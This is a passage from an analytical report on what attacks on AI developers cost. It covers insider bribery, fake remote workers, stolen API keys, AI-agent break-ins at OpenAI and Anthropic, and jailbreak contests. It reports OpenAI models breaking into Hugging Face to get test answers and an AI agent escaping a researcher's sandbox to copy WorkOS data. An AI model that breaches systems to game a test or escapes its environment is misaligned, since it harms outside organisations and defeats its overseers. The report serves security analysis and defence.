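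| 2025 | A BBC reporter | 25% of a future ransom | The reporter told the BBC and wrote about it |
| 2025 | An employee of the security company CrowdStrike | $25,000 | CrowdStrike fired the employee for sharing pictures of a work screen |
| 2025 | Staff at banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and technology companies | $3,000 to $15,000 | Unknown |

The journalist Brian Krebs reported that the $20,000 offers came from a member of Lapsus$, the group that later claimed the Mercor theft. The CrowdStrike figure comes from hackers who said they had agreed to pay it, and they may have exaggerated. The security company Check Point found the offers of $3,000 to $15,000 in advertisements on criminal forums.

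The amounts in these two tables range from $300 to more than $1 million, and much of the difference comes from what the insider can reach. A shop assistant can change one phone number in a few minutes. The Tesla employee would have had to help install malware on the company's network so that criminals could demand a large ransom.

None of these people worked for an AI developer. The closest match there is probably a contractor with a login to the developer's testing or support system, and $3,000 to $15,000 seems a reasonable guess for the bribe. The Discord group that gained access to Mythos used such a login and reportedly paid nothing. Even RAND's lone professional hacker, who scored only 1 for bribery, could have afforded the technician's $2,800.

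### When the employer pays the attacker

Some attackers avoid bribes by getting hired. North Korea has sent thousands of technology workers to apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented identities. Helpers in the United States receive the company laptops and keep them running so the workers appear to be in the country. The workers send most of their wages to the North Korean government, and some also steal data.

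Christina Chapman, who ran one of these "laptop farms" from her home in Arizona, helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 US companies. Prosecutors said the scheme earned more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per company. A successful applicant earns more than the application cost, so the cost per attempt in the formula can be negative. A judge sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025, but the workers were out of prosecutors' reach.

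In June 2025, the US Justice Department announced that an overseas worker in such a scheme had accessed restricted military technology at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

Ordinary hiring checks may not catch impostors. KnowBe4, a company that trains staff to recognise deception, hired a North Korean software engineer in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. The engineer had used a real American's identity and an AI-altered photograph. KnowBe4 noticed malicious software on the engineer's laptop and cut off the laptop's access within about 25 minutes. It might have taken much longer to notice a more patient worker who did the job well and copied a few documents a day, as Ding did.

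AI is making the deception easier. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers with weak English and limited programming skills were using Claude to pass interviews and then do the work. But employers have become more alert. Amazon's security chief said in December 2025 that the company had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024.

A false identity also doesn't guarantee useful access. A frontier developer is likely to interview a senior researcher in person and ask people who know them about their work. A remote contractor at one of its suppliers may face neither check, and the Mercor and Mythos cases suggest that such a job can still give useful access to the developer's secrets.

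### Refusal, exposure and prison

An attacker who offers a bribe has to reveal the plan to someone who may report it. Suppose that each person approached accepts with probability *a*, reports the offer with probability *r*, and otherwise ignores it. If the attacker keeps approaching people until one accepts or reports, then:

Chance that someone reports the offer first = *r* ÷ (*a* + *r*)

If 5% of the people approached accept a bribe and 5% report the offer (invented numbers), the attacker has an even chance of being reported before finding a willing insider. If 20% report it and 5% still accept, that chance rises to 80%. The Tesla case shows how much one report can matter. But an anonymous attacker in a country that won't arrest them may lose little more than a messaging account, and can try again at another company.

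The insider usually takes the greater risk. Someone who cares only about money should refuse any bribe smaller than their expected loss:

Smallest acceptable bribe = chance of getting caught × loss if caught

If the chance of getting caught were 20%, an invented figure, a support worker who would lose $10,000 in wages and fines should want a bribe of at least $2,000, and a researcher who would lose $5 million in pay and stock should want at least $1 million. Counting the risk of prison would raise both amounts. The difference in what insiders stand to lose would explain why the published prices vary so widely and why outsourced staff are the cheapest insiders to bribe.

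Prison terms for engineers who take trade secrets have often been short. The Apple case below comes from Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft* (2024). The U.S. Department of Justice announced the sentences in the Broadcom, self-driving car and missile detection cases.

| Engineer | What he took | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Xiaolang, Apple | A 25-page document on a self-driving car's circuit board | 120 days |
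| Kim, Broadcom | Trade secrets, before joining a new competitor | 8 months |
| Linwei Ding, Google | Designs for AI chips and supercomputers | 1 year minus a day |
| Anthony Levandowski, Google | Self-driving car secrets | 18 months |
| Chenguang Gong, a Californian research company | Missile detection technology, among more than 3,600 files | 46 months |

Levandowski never served his term, because President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. The longer sentence for missile technology suggests that judges treat military secrets more severely, and Williams got more than seven years for selling hacking tools to the Russian broker. The table includes only people who were caught and convicted, so it doesn't show how likely a thief is to go to prison.

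The formula also assumes that insiders weigh the risks sensibly, and Ding apparently didn't. He signed a false statement, asked a colleague to fake his attendance and promoted his start-up at a public event, all for a business that never built a product. A company can make bribery more expensive by paying its contractors better or by requiring two people to approve access, but neither would have changed the price of Ding's theft, because he wasn't asking for a bribe.

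## OpenCode: stolen keys to AI services

On the night of 16 October 2026, an intruder got into an old system at OpenCode, which makes an open-source AI programming tool. The intruder may have copied customers' API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and some customers soon reported charges for AI use that wasn't theirs. A thief with a working key doesn't have to bribe or deceive anyone at an AI developer, because the developer's servers accept the thief's requests as the customer's.

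### How an API key works

A customer's software sends its API key with every request. The developer's server uses the key to identify the account, runs the model and bills that account. Employees can confirm a login with a phone or a hardware security key, but software that sends requests all day runs without a person there to confirm each one, so the API key is often the only proof of who is calling.

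A stolen key normally works until someone revokes it. The owner's software keeps working too, so the owner may first learn of the theft from the bill.

A stolen key can also expose data. Some AI accounts store uploaded files and saved conversations, which a thief can read if the key has broad permissions. A key to a whole cloud account may also give access to databases and source code.

Login sessions have a similar weakness. After someone logs in, the service gives their browser a token so they don't have to enter their password again. In September 2026, Anthropic warned that malware was copying these tokens from users' devices and using up their paid access to Claude without needing their passwords, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026).

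### The breach of OpenCode Console

Console is an optional online service for teams that use OpenCode. A team saves its keys there, and Console uses them to pass requests to the AI developers, so team members never see the keys. Fewer people can therefore leak a key, but Console also stores many teams' keys in one place.

OpenCode said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked an outside AI service. It hasn't said how many people that is. In July, the company's chief executive claimed about 13 million monthly users for OpenCode as a whole, according to *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026). If all of them used Console, 1.4% would be about 182,000 people, but the true number is probably much lower. Keys stored on people's own computers for OpenCode's desktop and command-line programs were not at risk.

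The company emailed the affected users on the morning of 17 October and told them to revoke their keys with each AI developer. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) explains that deleting a key from Console would not have helped, because the developer would still accept the thief's copy. A Console spending limit would not have helped either, since the thief's requests didn't pass through Console.

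Some users reported losing money before OpenCode's email reached them. One reported losing $281 on an OpenAI key and $168 on an Anthropic key, and another reported losing $1,700. These losses are self-reported, and OpenCode has said only that the keys "may have been exposed". But *OpenCode 遭攻击* (杨, 2026) reports that some users had received usage alerts from OpenAI and Anthropic before OpenCode wrote to them, so someone had likely copied at least some of the keys and was using them.

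AI developers can revoke a customer's key themselves. By 18 October, an Anthropic employee had said the company had revoked every Claude key it believed had leaked, according to 新智元's *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (2026). That protected customers who hadn't read the email, though their own software would also have stopped working until they installed a new key.

OpenCode said it had been shutting down the old system, but did not say what the system did or how the intruder reached it. It described the breach as "related to a large-scale distillation attack". Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which takes a huge number of answers. Anthropic said in September that the labs behind such campaigns reach its models partly through stolen API keys. A lab might want OpenCode's customers' keys for that purpose, but OpenCode has not named anyone or explained the connection.

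### Other companies that held customers' keys

OpenCode was one of several such victims in October. The security company Wiz counted at least nine platforms hit that month, according to KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026). Many of these companies run their customers' software, and the customers give them passwords and keys as environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it runs. A hosting company can encrypt these settings, but it has to decrypt them to run the program, so an intruder who gets far enough into its systems may be able to decrypt them too.

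This happened at Railway, a hosting company. Its engineers noticed an intruder on 20 October, six and a half hours after the first exploit. Railway's *Incident Report* (2026) says the intruder decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000.

Northflank, another hosting company, gave a blunter warning on 30 October. Its *Status Page* (2026) told customers to assume the intruder had decrypted all their variables and to replace every key. About 90 minutes after the first public notice, it added that several users had confirmed that someone had used their AI keys. A day after the breach, Northflank had not said how the intruder got in, how many customers were affected or which AI services were involved.

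Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October and lost data as well as keys. In the first, a criminal group took billing details and customers' secrets. In the second, attackers reached the company's development machines through a cloud supplier and took datasets and other AI-related data, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The breaches also affected some customers of Notion, which makes workplace software, who may never have heard of Fireworks.

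By 4 November, Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for developers, had also disclosed a hack. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) connects these incidents with thefts of AI access and hackers' use of AI tools.

The intrusion at WorkOS, which sells login software to other companies, turned out to be unintended. The company's first notice, on 2 November, described an intruder using an AI hacking tool. Four days later, WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) explained that an AI agent had escaped from a security researcher's test environment. The agent reached an internal sales tool that was open to the internet and accepted a weak, predictable credential meant for software development. It copied contact details and summaries of customer conversations, but no AI keys, and the researcher said they had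 deleted the data. The agent had first entered the tool five days before WorkOS noticed.

Criminals use such agents deliberately. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a September 2026 report from Google that a group seeking money had used a system of several AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations in under six hours. Even 2,000 credentials in six hours would be about one every 11 seconds. If the operation had cost $10,000 (an invented figure), each credential would have cost the group $5.

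### Keys that companies publish by mistake

Thieves can find some keys in public code, where programmers have left them. In a study published in November 2025, Wiz searched GitHub for secrets belonging to companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. It found working secrets from 65% of the companies it examined. Besides current code, Wiz searched deleted copies, old versions and employees' personal projects, so a quick search would find fewer. The secrets included many kinds of credential, not just keys to AI models.

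Almost half of Wiz's warnings about the leaks either failed to reach the company or got no reply. Someone reporting a leak has to find the right person at the company, while a thief can use the key immediately.

In another survey, Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked secrets, scanned millions of websites and found 2,863 working Google keys that gave access to Gemini, Google's AI model. Developers had put these keys on web pages for public services such as Google Maps, where they were meant to be visible and were safe at the time. The keys later worked for Gemini too, so their owners had exposed a paid AI service without changing anything on their sites.

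Rankiteo's *OpenAI* (2026), a second-hand summary from February 2026, gives a larger number on weaker evidence: more than 8,000 publicly accessible OpenAI keys. Owners may already have cancelled many of them, so the number a thief could use may be lower.

These surveys help explain why RAND's experts gave even amateurs a 40% to 60% chance of success with exposed passwords and keys. Criminals can also steal keys in bulk through a poisoned package, as the LiteLLM attackers did.

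### Prices and bills

Google uses the name LLMjacking for running AI models on someone else's account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, handled that year. The victims included banks and other financial firms, retailers, technology companies and transport companies, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). The attackers most often gained access with a stolen cloud credential.

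Often one group breaks into companies to steal access, and another runs services that pool the stolen access and sell it to subscribers. One such service, Jet Night, offers unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models for about $60 a month. Markovic (2026) reports in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* that a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's researchers think Jet Night could make a profit at its price only by using stolen keys.

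Herley described criminals who get access to something but can't turn it into money. This market removes much of that difficulty, because a thief with a working AI key can pass it to a service that already has paying customers. The product is unreliable, though. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the thefts and revoked their keys.

Victims lose far more than the sellers are likely to earn. One of Jet Night's suppliers of stolen keys made more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. Jet Night would have to sell almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 each to take in that much.

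The size of a bill depends on how fast the thief uses the model and how long the key keeps working:

Victim's loss = charges per hour × hours until someone revokes the key

| Victim | How long the thief used the key | Charges | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers in Mexico | 2 days | $82,000 | $1,700 |
| METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | 3 weeks | $600,000 | $1,200 |
| Unnamed organisation in Google's report | Under 8 hours | Nearly $1 million | About $125,000 |

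The developers in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month. According to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, they asked Google to reduce the charge for the stolen Gemini use in February 2026, but said Google had not offered to. When the customer has to pay for stolen use, the AI company has less reason to stop it quickly.

Northflank issued its public notice almost two hours after its first alert. In that time, a thief spending $125,000 an hour, the highest rate in the table, would have cost one customer about $240,000. Keys that expire quickly or have a spending limit would reduce such losses.

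These are also among the largest bills anyone has reported, and most victims probably lose much less. OpenCode's users described losses ranging from a few hundred dollars to $1,700.

### Three weeks of free use at METR

METR took weeks to notice a thief, even though it is an expert organisation that has security consultants and depends on AI developers' trust. METR (2026) explains that in March a researcher was running AI agents through a home-made app on a personal cloud machine. A flaw in the app silently turned off its login check, which left the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the machine and stole a key to publicly available models.

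The theft was hard to notice because METR's own tests use enormous amounts of AI and often produce error messages. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill. METR had no way to set a spending limit on that key. METR lost no money, but the thief used about $600,000 worth of the developer's computing.

METR keeps its more sensitive keys separate, including some that give access to unreleased models or models without their usual safeguards. The researcher whose key leaked had no access to those. If the attacker had stolen one of them instead, they could have used a restricted model for weeks, as an outsider did in the Mythos case. In May, METR learned that a second group of hackers was targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. METR found no evidence that they obtained any private data.

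### Access to a model without its weights

None of the stolen keys at METR or OpenCode would have let a thief download a frontier model. A key to a company's model storage is much more dangerous. In its 2025 study, Wiz found a leaked token from one unnamed AI company that gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anyone who found that token could probably have copied the weights. Google has also seen extortion groups steal companies' own models, along with their source code and research.

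Frontier developers are unlikely to protect their best weights with a single token of this kind. Smaller companies that train or customise their own models may well do so, and a token forgotten in an old copy of some code could let an attacker steal their model.

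## OpenAI and Anthropic: break-ins by researchers using AI agents

An attacker without a stolen key or an insider can still look for flaws in a company's software. This used to take scarce experts weeks or months. In 2026, two security companies got into internal systems at OpenAI and Anthropic using AI agents, which are models that run programs and work through a task in many steps. Hacktron took less than three days and Cathedral less than 12 hours. Both were doing security research and told the developers what they had found.

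### Hacktron and OpenAI

Hacktron is a small company, and the three people who broke into OpenAI work in India, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The three, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, give their own account in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), which they wrote under the online names rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob.

The researchers combined a weakness in the third-party software that runs OpenAI's public help forum with a fault in OpenAI's own login system. This let them take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who had logged in to the forum, including several OpenAI employees. The same accounts work for Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One employee had connected Codex to the company's internal code, so the researchers could reach that code too.

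To prove this without learning any secrets, the researchers had the employee's Codex account propose a harmless code change, then stopped. The change would have no effect unless someone at OpenAI accepted it.

| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | The researchers start examining the forum's software |
| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 | They gain control of the forum |
| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 | They report the problem to OpenAI |
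| 25 July, 13:30–15:30 | They enter an employee's account, propose the code change and stop testing |
| 25 July, 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its part |
| 28 July | The forum software's maker publishes a fix |
| 1 September | OpenAI pays a $6,500 bounty |

OpenAI fixed the login fault about 14 hours after the first report, which was fast, particularly for a Saturday. But a criminal wouldn't have reported it, so OpenAI would have had to notice the intrusion itself.

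The researchers reportedly spent less than $3,000 on AI use for the whole break-in. That is less than a third of the price of a single zero-day, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put at $10,000 or more.

The $6,500 bounty was small too. OpenAI had raised its maximum reward to $100,000 in 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. It told the researchers that the $6,500 was only for the login fault on its own side, which it has not publicly described, according to The Hacker News. Its bounty rules excluded testing of the forum, which another company hosts. The exclusion may make sense as a rule about whose property researchers can test, but it doesn't stop criminals, and the forum led to employees' accounts.

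### One model failed and the next succeeded

The researchers began with Claude Opus 4.8, which found the flaw in the forum's software but couldn't turn it into a reliable attack. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, they used it to build a working attack overnight (Bradbury, 2026, *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*).

This is unusually good evidence that a better model can make an attack easier, because the team, the target and the flaw all stayed the same. It is only one case, and the researchers may have learned something from the first attempt that helped with the second. Even so, an estimate of the attack's difficulty made on Thursday 23 July would have been out of date by Saturday.

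The flaw in the forum's software also affected dozens of other major online services. A criminal who had found it first could have spread the cost of the attack over all of them, as TeamPCP did with LiteLLM.

Some commentators think the headlines gave Claude too much credit. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, points out that people chose the target and found the way from the forum to the internal code, while the model helped write one part of the attack. He blames OpenAI for weaknesses that a competent security team should have dealt with. The researchers' account supports him on who did what. They already suspected that the forum could lead to other OpenAI services, and they gave the model a narrow task. Yet they couldn't complete that task with the older model, so Claude's contribution may have made the attack practical in three days.

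### Cathedral and Anthropic

Cathedral sells AI security tools to government and business. Former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, founded the company months before its break-in became public. In October 2026, *The Washington Post* reported on a draft of Cathedral's findings.

Cathedral said its agents had found a way into Anthropic's systems in less than 12 hours. They exploited flaws in outside software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. They reached data including meeting records, salaries, job offers and Slack conversations about advanced AI models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which relays the *Post*'s reporting.

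Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems. These held business contact details for some customers and partners, along with basic records of user accounts. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach customers' messages to its models, the models' answers, the code of its AI systems or the model weights.

Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, which suggests that the monitoring missed the rest. It said it cut off the access the same day. That is much faster than METR's three weeks with a stolen key, or the 19 months before Google searched for Ding's first uploads, but a thief could still copy many salary lists and chat messages in a few hours.

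Anthropic found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. It turned off the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix, and it informed federal officials.

Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about the significance of the break-in and how Cathedral conducted it. Cathedral's draft described a serious gap between new attack capabilities and the defences around America's most vulnerable technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security and had not fully followed the bounty rules or accurately disclosed everything it did inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible.

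Cathedral sells AI security tools and benefits from a frightening report, while Anthropic benefits from a reassuring one. Cathedral's claim about minimal access is hard for outsiders to check, especially if Anthropic is right that the disclosure was incomplete. Neither side disputes that the researchers got in through outside software.

Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at the *Post*'s request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He thought that managing the outside applications that connect to a company's systems is difficult for every company, but that Anthropic could have done better.

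An unnamed Trump administration official was more alarmed, arguing that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this, China might not be far behind (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The description understates Cathedral's resources, since the company had raised $160 million and investors valued it at $1.4 billion. The conclusion is still reasonable, because a state has even more money and doesn't need a bounty programme's permission.

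### Hugging Face

Another break-in that summer happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. On 11 July, without a human attacker choosing the target, the models broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to look for the answers to the test. They worked their way to the live database that held them, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

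Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible and called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The two companies then worked together to find out how much harm the models had done.

The models reportedly did in hours what would have taken a skilled person weeks, so Hugging Face had much less time to notice the intrusion than if the intruder had been human. It also had little reason to expect this one, because few security teams would list the answers to a test among their company's most valuable data.

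Hugging Face also used AI to defend itself, choosing a Chinese model. Thomas Wolf, its co-founder and chief science officer, said the attack had strengthened his belief that defenders need wide access to open models, according to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. His company promotes open models, so he had a commercial reason to draw that lesson. But a defender that can run a model on its own machines doesn't need another company's permission to use it in an emergency.

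The security expert Thomas Ptacek doubted that the attack required a frontier model. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he said he believed an open-weights model from 2025, with suitable tools, could break into most networks in a similar way. Anyone can download such a model, and its developer can't then cut off their access.

Hacktron's experience seems to contradict this, since Opus 4.8 was much newer than any 2025 model and still failed. But the two tasks may differ in difficulty. Searching a network for unsecured access points mostly takes patience, which agents have plenty of. Turning an obscure flaw into a reliable attack takes more skill and may require a better model. If so, careless companies are already cheap to attack with old models, and newer models are making it cheaper to attack careful companies too.

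### Criminal use against Mexican agencies

Criminals had been using AI agents for months before these incidents. In February 2026, the security company Gambit Security reported that an unknown hacker had used Claude to break into several Mexican government agencies, starting in December 2025. The hacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, which Gambit said included taxpayer and voter records. Claude refused some requests but carried out many others. The hacker also asked ChatGPT for help.

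Anthropic banned the accounts involved. Some of the agencies that Gambit named denied that anyone had broken in, so the full extent of the theft is uncertain. Like Hacktron and Cathedral, Gambit sells security services.

The Mexican agencies were probably easier targets than a frontier developer, but the case is relevant because the attacker had no bounty programme or legal protection and seems to have run a large operation without a large team. The attacker also used models at least a generation older than the one Hacktron used.

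Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made a few important decisions. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

### How much labour an agent saves

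The cost of a technical attack now has two main parts:

Cost per attempt = AI bill + (hours of human work × hourly wage)

Pedhapati gave figures for both parts in an earlier project. In April 2026, he described using Claude Opus 4.6 to build a working attack on an outdated version of Chrome. It took a week, $2,283 in AI charges and about 20 hours of his own time, which he spent getting the model out of dead ends. Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* values his time at $200 an hour, which brings the total cost to about $6,283 and makes his time almost two-thirds of it. The figure in the headline covers only the AI charges.

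Suppose a break-in would take experts 200 hours without AI. At $200 an hour, it would cost $40,000. If an agent does 85% of the work and costs $3,000 to run, the experts work for 30 hours and the total falls to $9,000. The 200 hours and the $3,000 are invented, but they show why the saving is smaller than the agent's share of the work. The total falls by 77.5% rather than 85% because the agent also costs money.

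The time that AI agents save may matter more than the money. Someone running ten agents can examine ten targets at once, day and night, while an expert working alone can examine only one. RAND's two weaker attacker classes have only days or weeks for an operation, so they couldn't do work that used to take months, whatever their budget.

### Expertise

The $3,000 and 12 hours don't include the years people spent learning to do this. Pedhapati, a founder of Hacktron and its chief technical officer, had previously found serious flaws in Discord and the popular code editor VS Code, according to Hacktron. In 2022, he presented research at two leading hacking conferences on how to compromise 20 widely used applications, including Microsoft Teams. He had also found critical flaws in OpenAI's web browser.

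His team at Hacktron earned $170,000 from a single company's bounty programme. Few people have such a record, and an amateur with $3,000 and the same model would probably not have known that a help forum was worth attacking. Even an expert had to spend 20 hours redirecting the older model when it hit dead ends.

Expertise also helps people recognise when a model is wrong. OpenAI runs a programme that uses AI to find flaws in open-source software, and acknowledges that its models produce many false alarms. Engineers from the security company Trail of Bits check every finding by hand before they report it. False alarms are probably less of a problem for attackers, because an attacker with a copy of the software can try the attack and see whether it works.

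This need for experts is likely to shrink. Opus 5 did overnight what its predecessor couldn't do with the same experts in charge, and the models at Hugging Face apparently had nobody to help them when they got stuck.

### Failed attempts

Companies publish the break-ins that worked. The 72 hours do not include Hacktron's earlier work. The company had begun studying frontier AI companies a few months before July, and its researchers had already looked at the forum's software and considered it a difficult target.

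Cathedral's 12-hour figure is similarly incomplete. Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into software that Anthropic wrote itself. If that took four days (an invented figure), the whole effort lasted nine times as long as the reported 12 hours. Because Anthropic's own software held up, the attackers moved on to software it had bought, which is an example of the weakest-link problem.

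A study by Anthropic is one of the few that count failed attempts. Its researchers had AI agents examine 2,849 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) with no known flaws, and ran the attacks only in a simulation. GPT-5 found two flaws at a total cost of $3,476, and the resulting attacks would have earned $3,694.

Each attempt therefore cost about $1.22, and about one in 1,400 succeeded, so each flaw cost $1,738 to find. A report that described only the two successful attempts could have made the cost look like $2.44. The profit would have been only $218 before paying anyone for their time, though a newer model might do much better.

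### Legal protection

Researchers who follow a bounty programme's rules have little reason to fear prison. OpenAI says it values the input of hackers who act in good faith. Hacktron's researchers published their names, contacted friends at OpenAI directly and received a payment, even though they had tested a forum the rules excluded. They didn't need to hide their location or worry that using Claude under their own names would lead the police to them.

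A criminal has to pay for all of this secrecy and also faces an expected penalty. In the earlier invented example, the expected penalty for the buyer of stolen passwords was $4,000, more than Hacktron's whole AI bill.

The table below estimates what a similar break-in might cost a criminal team that has to pay experts. It assumes that three people each work 30 hours, that one project in five succeeds, and that the team faces the same expected penalty. Only the AI bill and the hourly wage come from Hacktron's own projects.

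| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| AI use | $3,000 |
| 90 hours of expert work at $200 an hour | $18,000 |
| One project | $21,000 |
| Five projects, of which one succeeds | $105,000 |
| Expected penalty | $4,000 |
| Expected cost per success | $109,000 |

On these assumptions, a success costs about 36 times the AI bill. That is still only about a tenth of the $1 million budget that RAND assumes for one crime syndicate operation. Experts working for themselves pay no wages, so they could spend as little as $15,000 in cash on all five projects.

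Legal protection also restricts what an attacker can do. Hacktron's researchers avoided sensitive information and stopped within hours of getting in. Criminals would have had to spend more than the researchers did, but they could have stayed until someone noticed them and gained much more from the same access.

### The distance to the weights

Neither Hacktron nor Cathedral reported reaching any model weights. Hacktron got as far as OpenAI's internal code store, and Cathedral as far as business records and messages. OpenAI said in 2024 that access to its weights needed approval from several people, so an employee's programming assistant account should not be enough to copy them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many more steps an attacker would need, because the researchers deliberately didn't look.

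In May 2026, attackers had already gained access to a limited part of OpenAI's internal code through a poisoned software package that infected two employees' devices, The Hacker News reports. OpenAI said the attackers took only a small number of credentials. Two groups using different methods thus got into the company's code within about three months. There is no public report of anyone stealing its frontier weights.

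An attacker who wants know-how needs much less access. Cathedral reached Slack messages about advanced AI models, but it is not public whether the messages described any new training methods. If they did, Anthropic's statement that its code and weights were untouched would be less reassuring.

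## Jailbreak contests and hidden instructions: attacks through the model's input

Hacktron and Cathedral broke into software around the models, but an attacker can also write text that makes a model itself misbehave, without breaking into anything. A jailbreak is input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to block. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them against its user's interest.

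| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the input | The person using the model | A stranger whose text the model reads |
| Who is harmed | Usually people outside the conversation, such as the victim of a cyberattack | The model's user, or the user's employer |
| What the attacker gains | Forbidden answers or help | The user's data, or actions taken in the user's name |
| What the attacker needs | An account | A way to put text where the model will read it |

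Neither attack gives the attacker the weights, because a model's answers don't contain them. RAND allowed for one exception, in which input makes a model run harmful code on the company's own machines, but treated this only as a possible first step toward stealing the weights. Unlike poisoned training data, neither attack changes the model.

### Anthropic's 2025 contest

There is better evidence about the price of jailbreaks than about the price of most other attacks, because developers pay people to attempt jailbreaks and publish the results. Anthropic protects Claude partly with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check a model's input and output and block dangerous material. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two rounds of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it was protected by classifiers. Contestants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach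 that works on a whole range of forbidden questions.

In the first round, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, but nobody found one. However, this version of the classifiers refused too many harmless questions to be practical, which accounted for some of its strength.

The second round was a public demonstration in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. No one got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total, including $20,000 for the one jailbreak of the four that it judged universal.

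The estimated cost of this work depends heavily on the hourly rate. At $200 an hour, Security Affairs' value for an expert's time, 3,700 hours would cost $740,000. But the prizes came to only about $15 an hour, and many people presumably took part for fun or for their reputation. A criminal can't openly recruit hundreds of volunteers and would probably have to pay more per hour, but could save money by hiring only the most skilled people.

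The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fix any weakness it found.

The demonstration also shows how much the price depends on how broad the jailbreak has to be:

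| Result | Number who achieved it | Total hours per success |
|---|---|---|
| An answer to the first question | 339 | 11 |
| Answers to all eight questions | 4 | 925 |
| Answers to all eight with a universal jailbreak | 1 | 3,700 |

The figure for the first question is too high because participants spent many of those hours on later questions. Even so, finding a universal jailbreak took over 300 times as many hours per success as getting a single answer.

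Anthropic also tested the classifiers with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In the cost formula, the attacker would need about 23 attempts per success instead of 1.2. But real attackers don't choose their attempts at random, and one who finds a jailbreak that still works can reuse it.

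### Ten minutes or seven hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, often in partnership with their developers. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. It compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological weapons. Its experts jailbroke the earlier model in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later model took them more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

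At $200 an hour, that is about $33 for the earlier model and at least $1,400 for the later one. Both are far below the $740,000 from Anthropic's demonstration, largely because the contest total includes the time of everyone who failed, many of whom were probably beginners. UK AISI's testers are professionals, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer. Anthropic and UK AISI also used different tests of success, so the hours are only roughly comparable.

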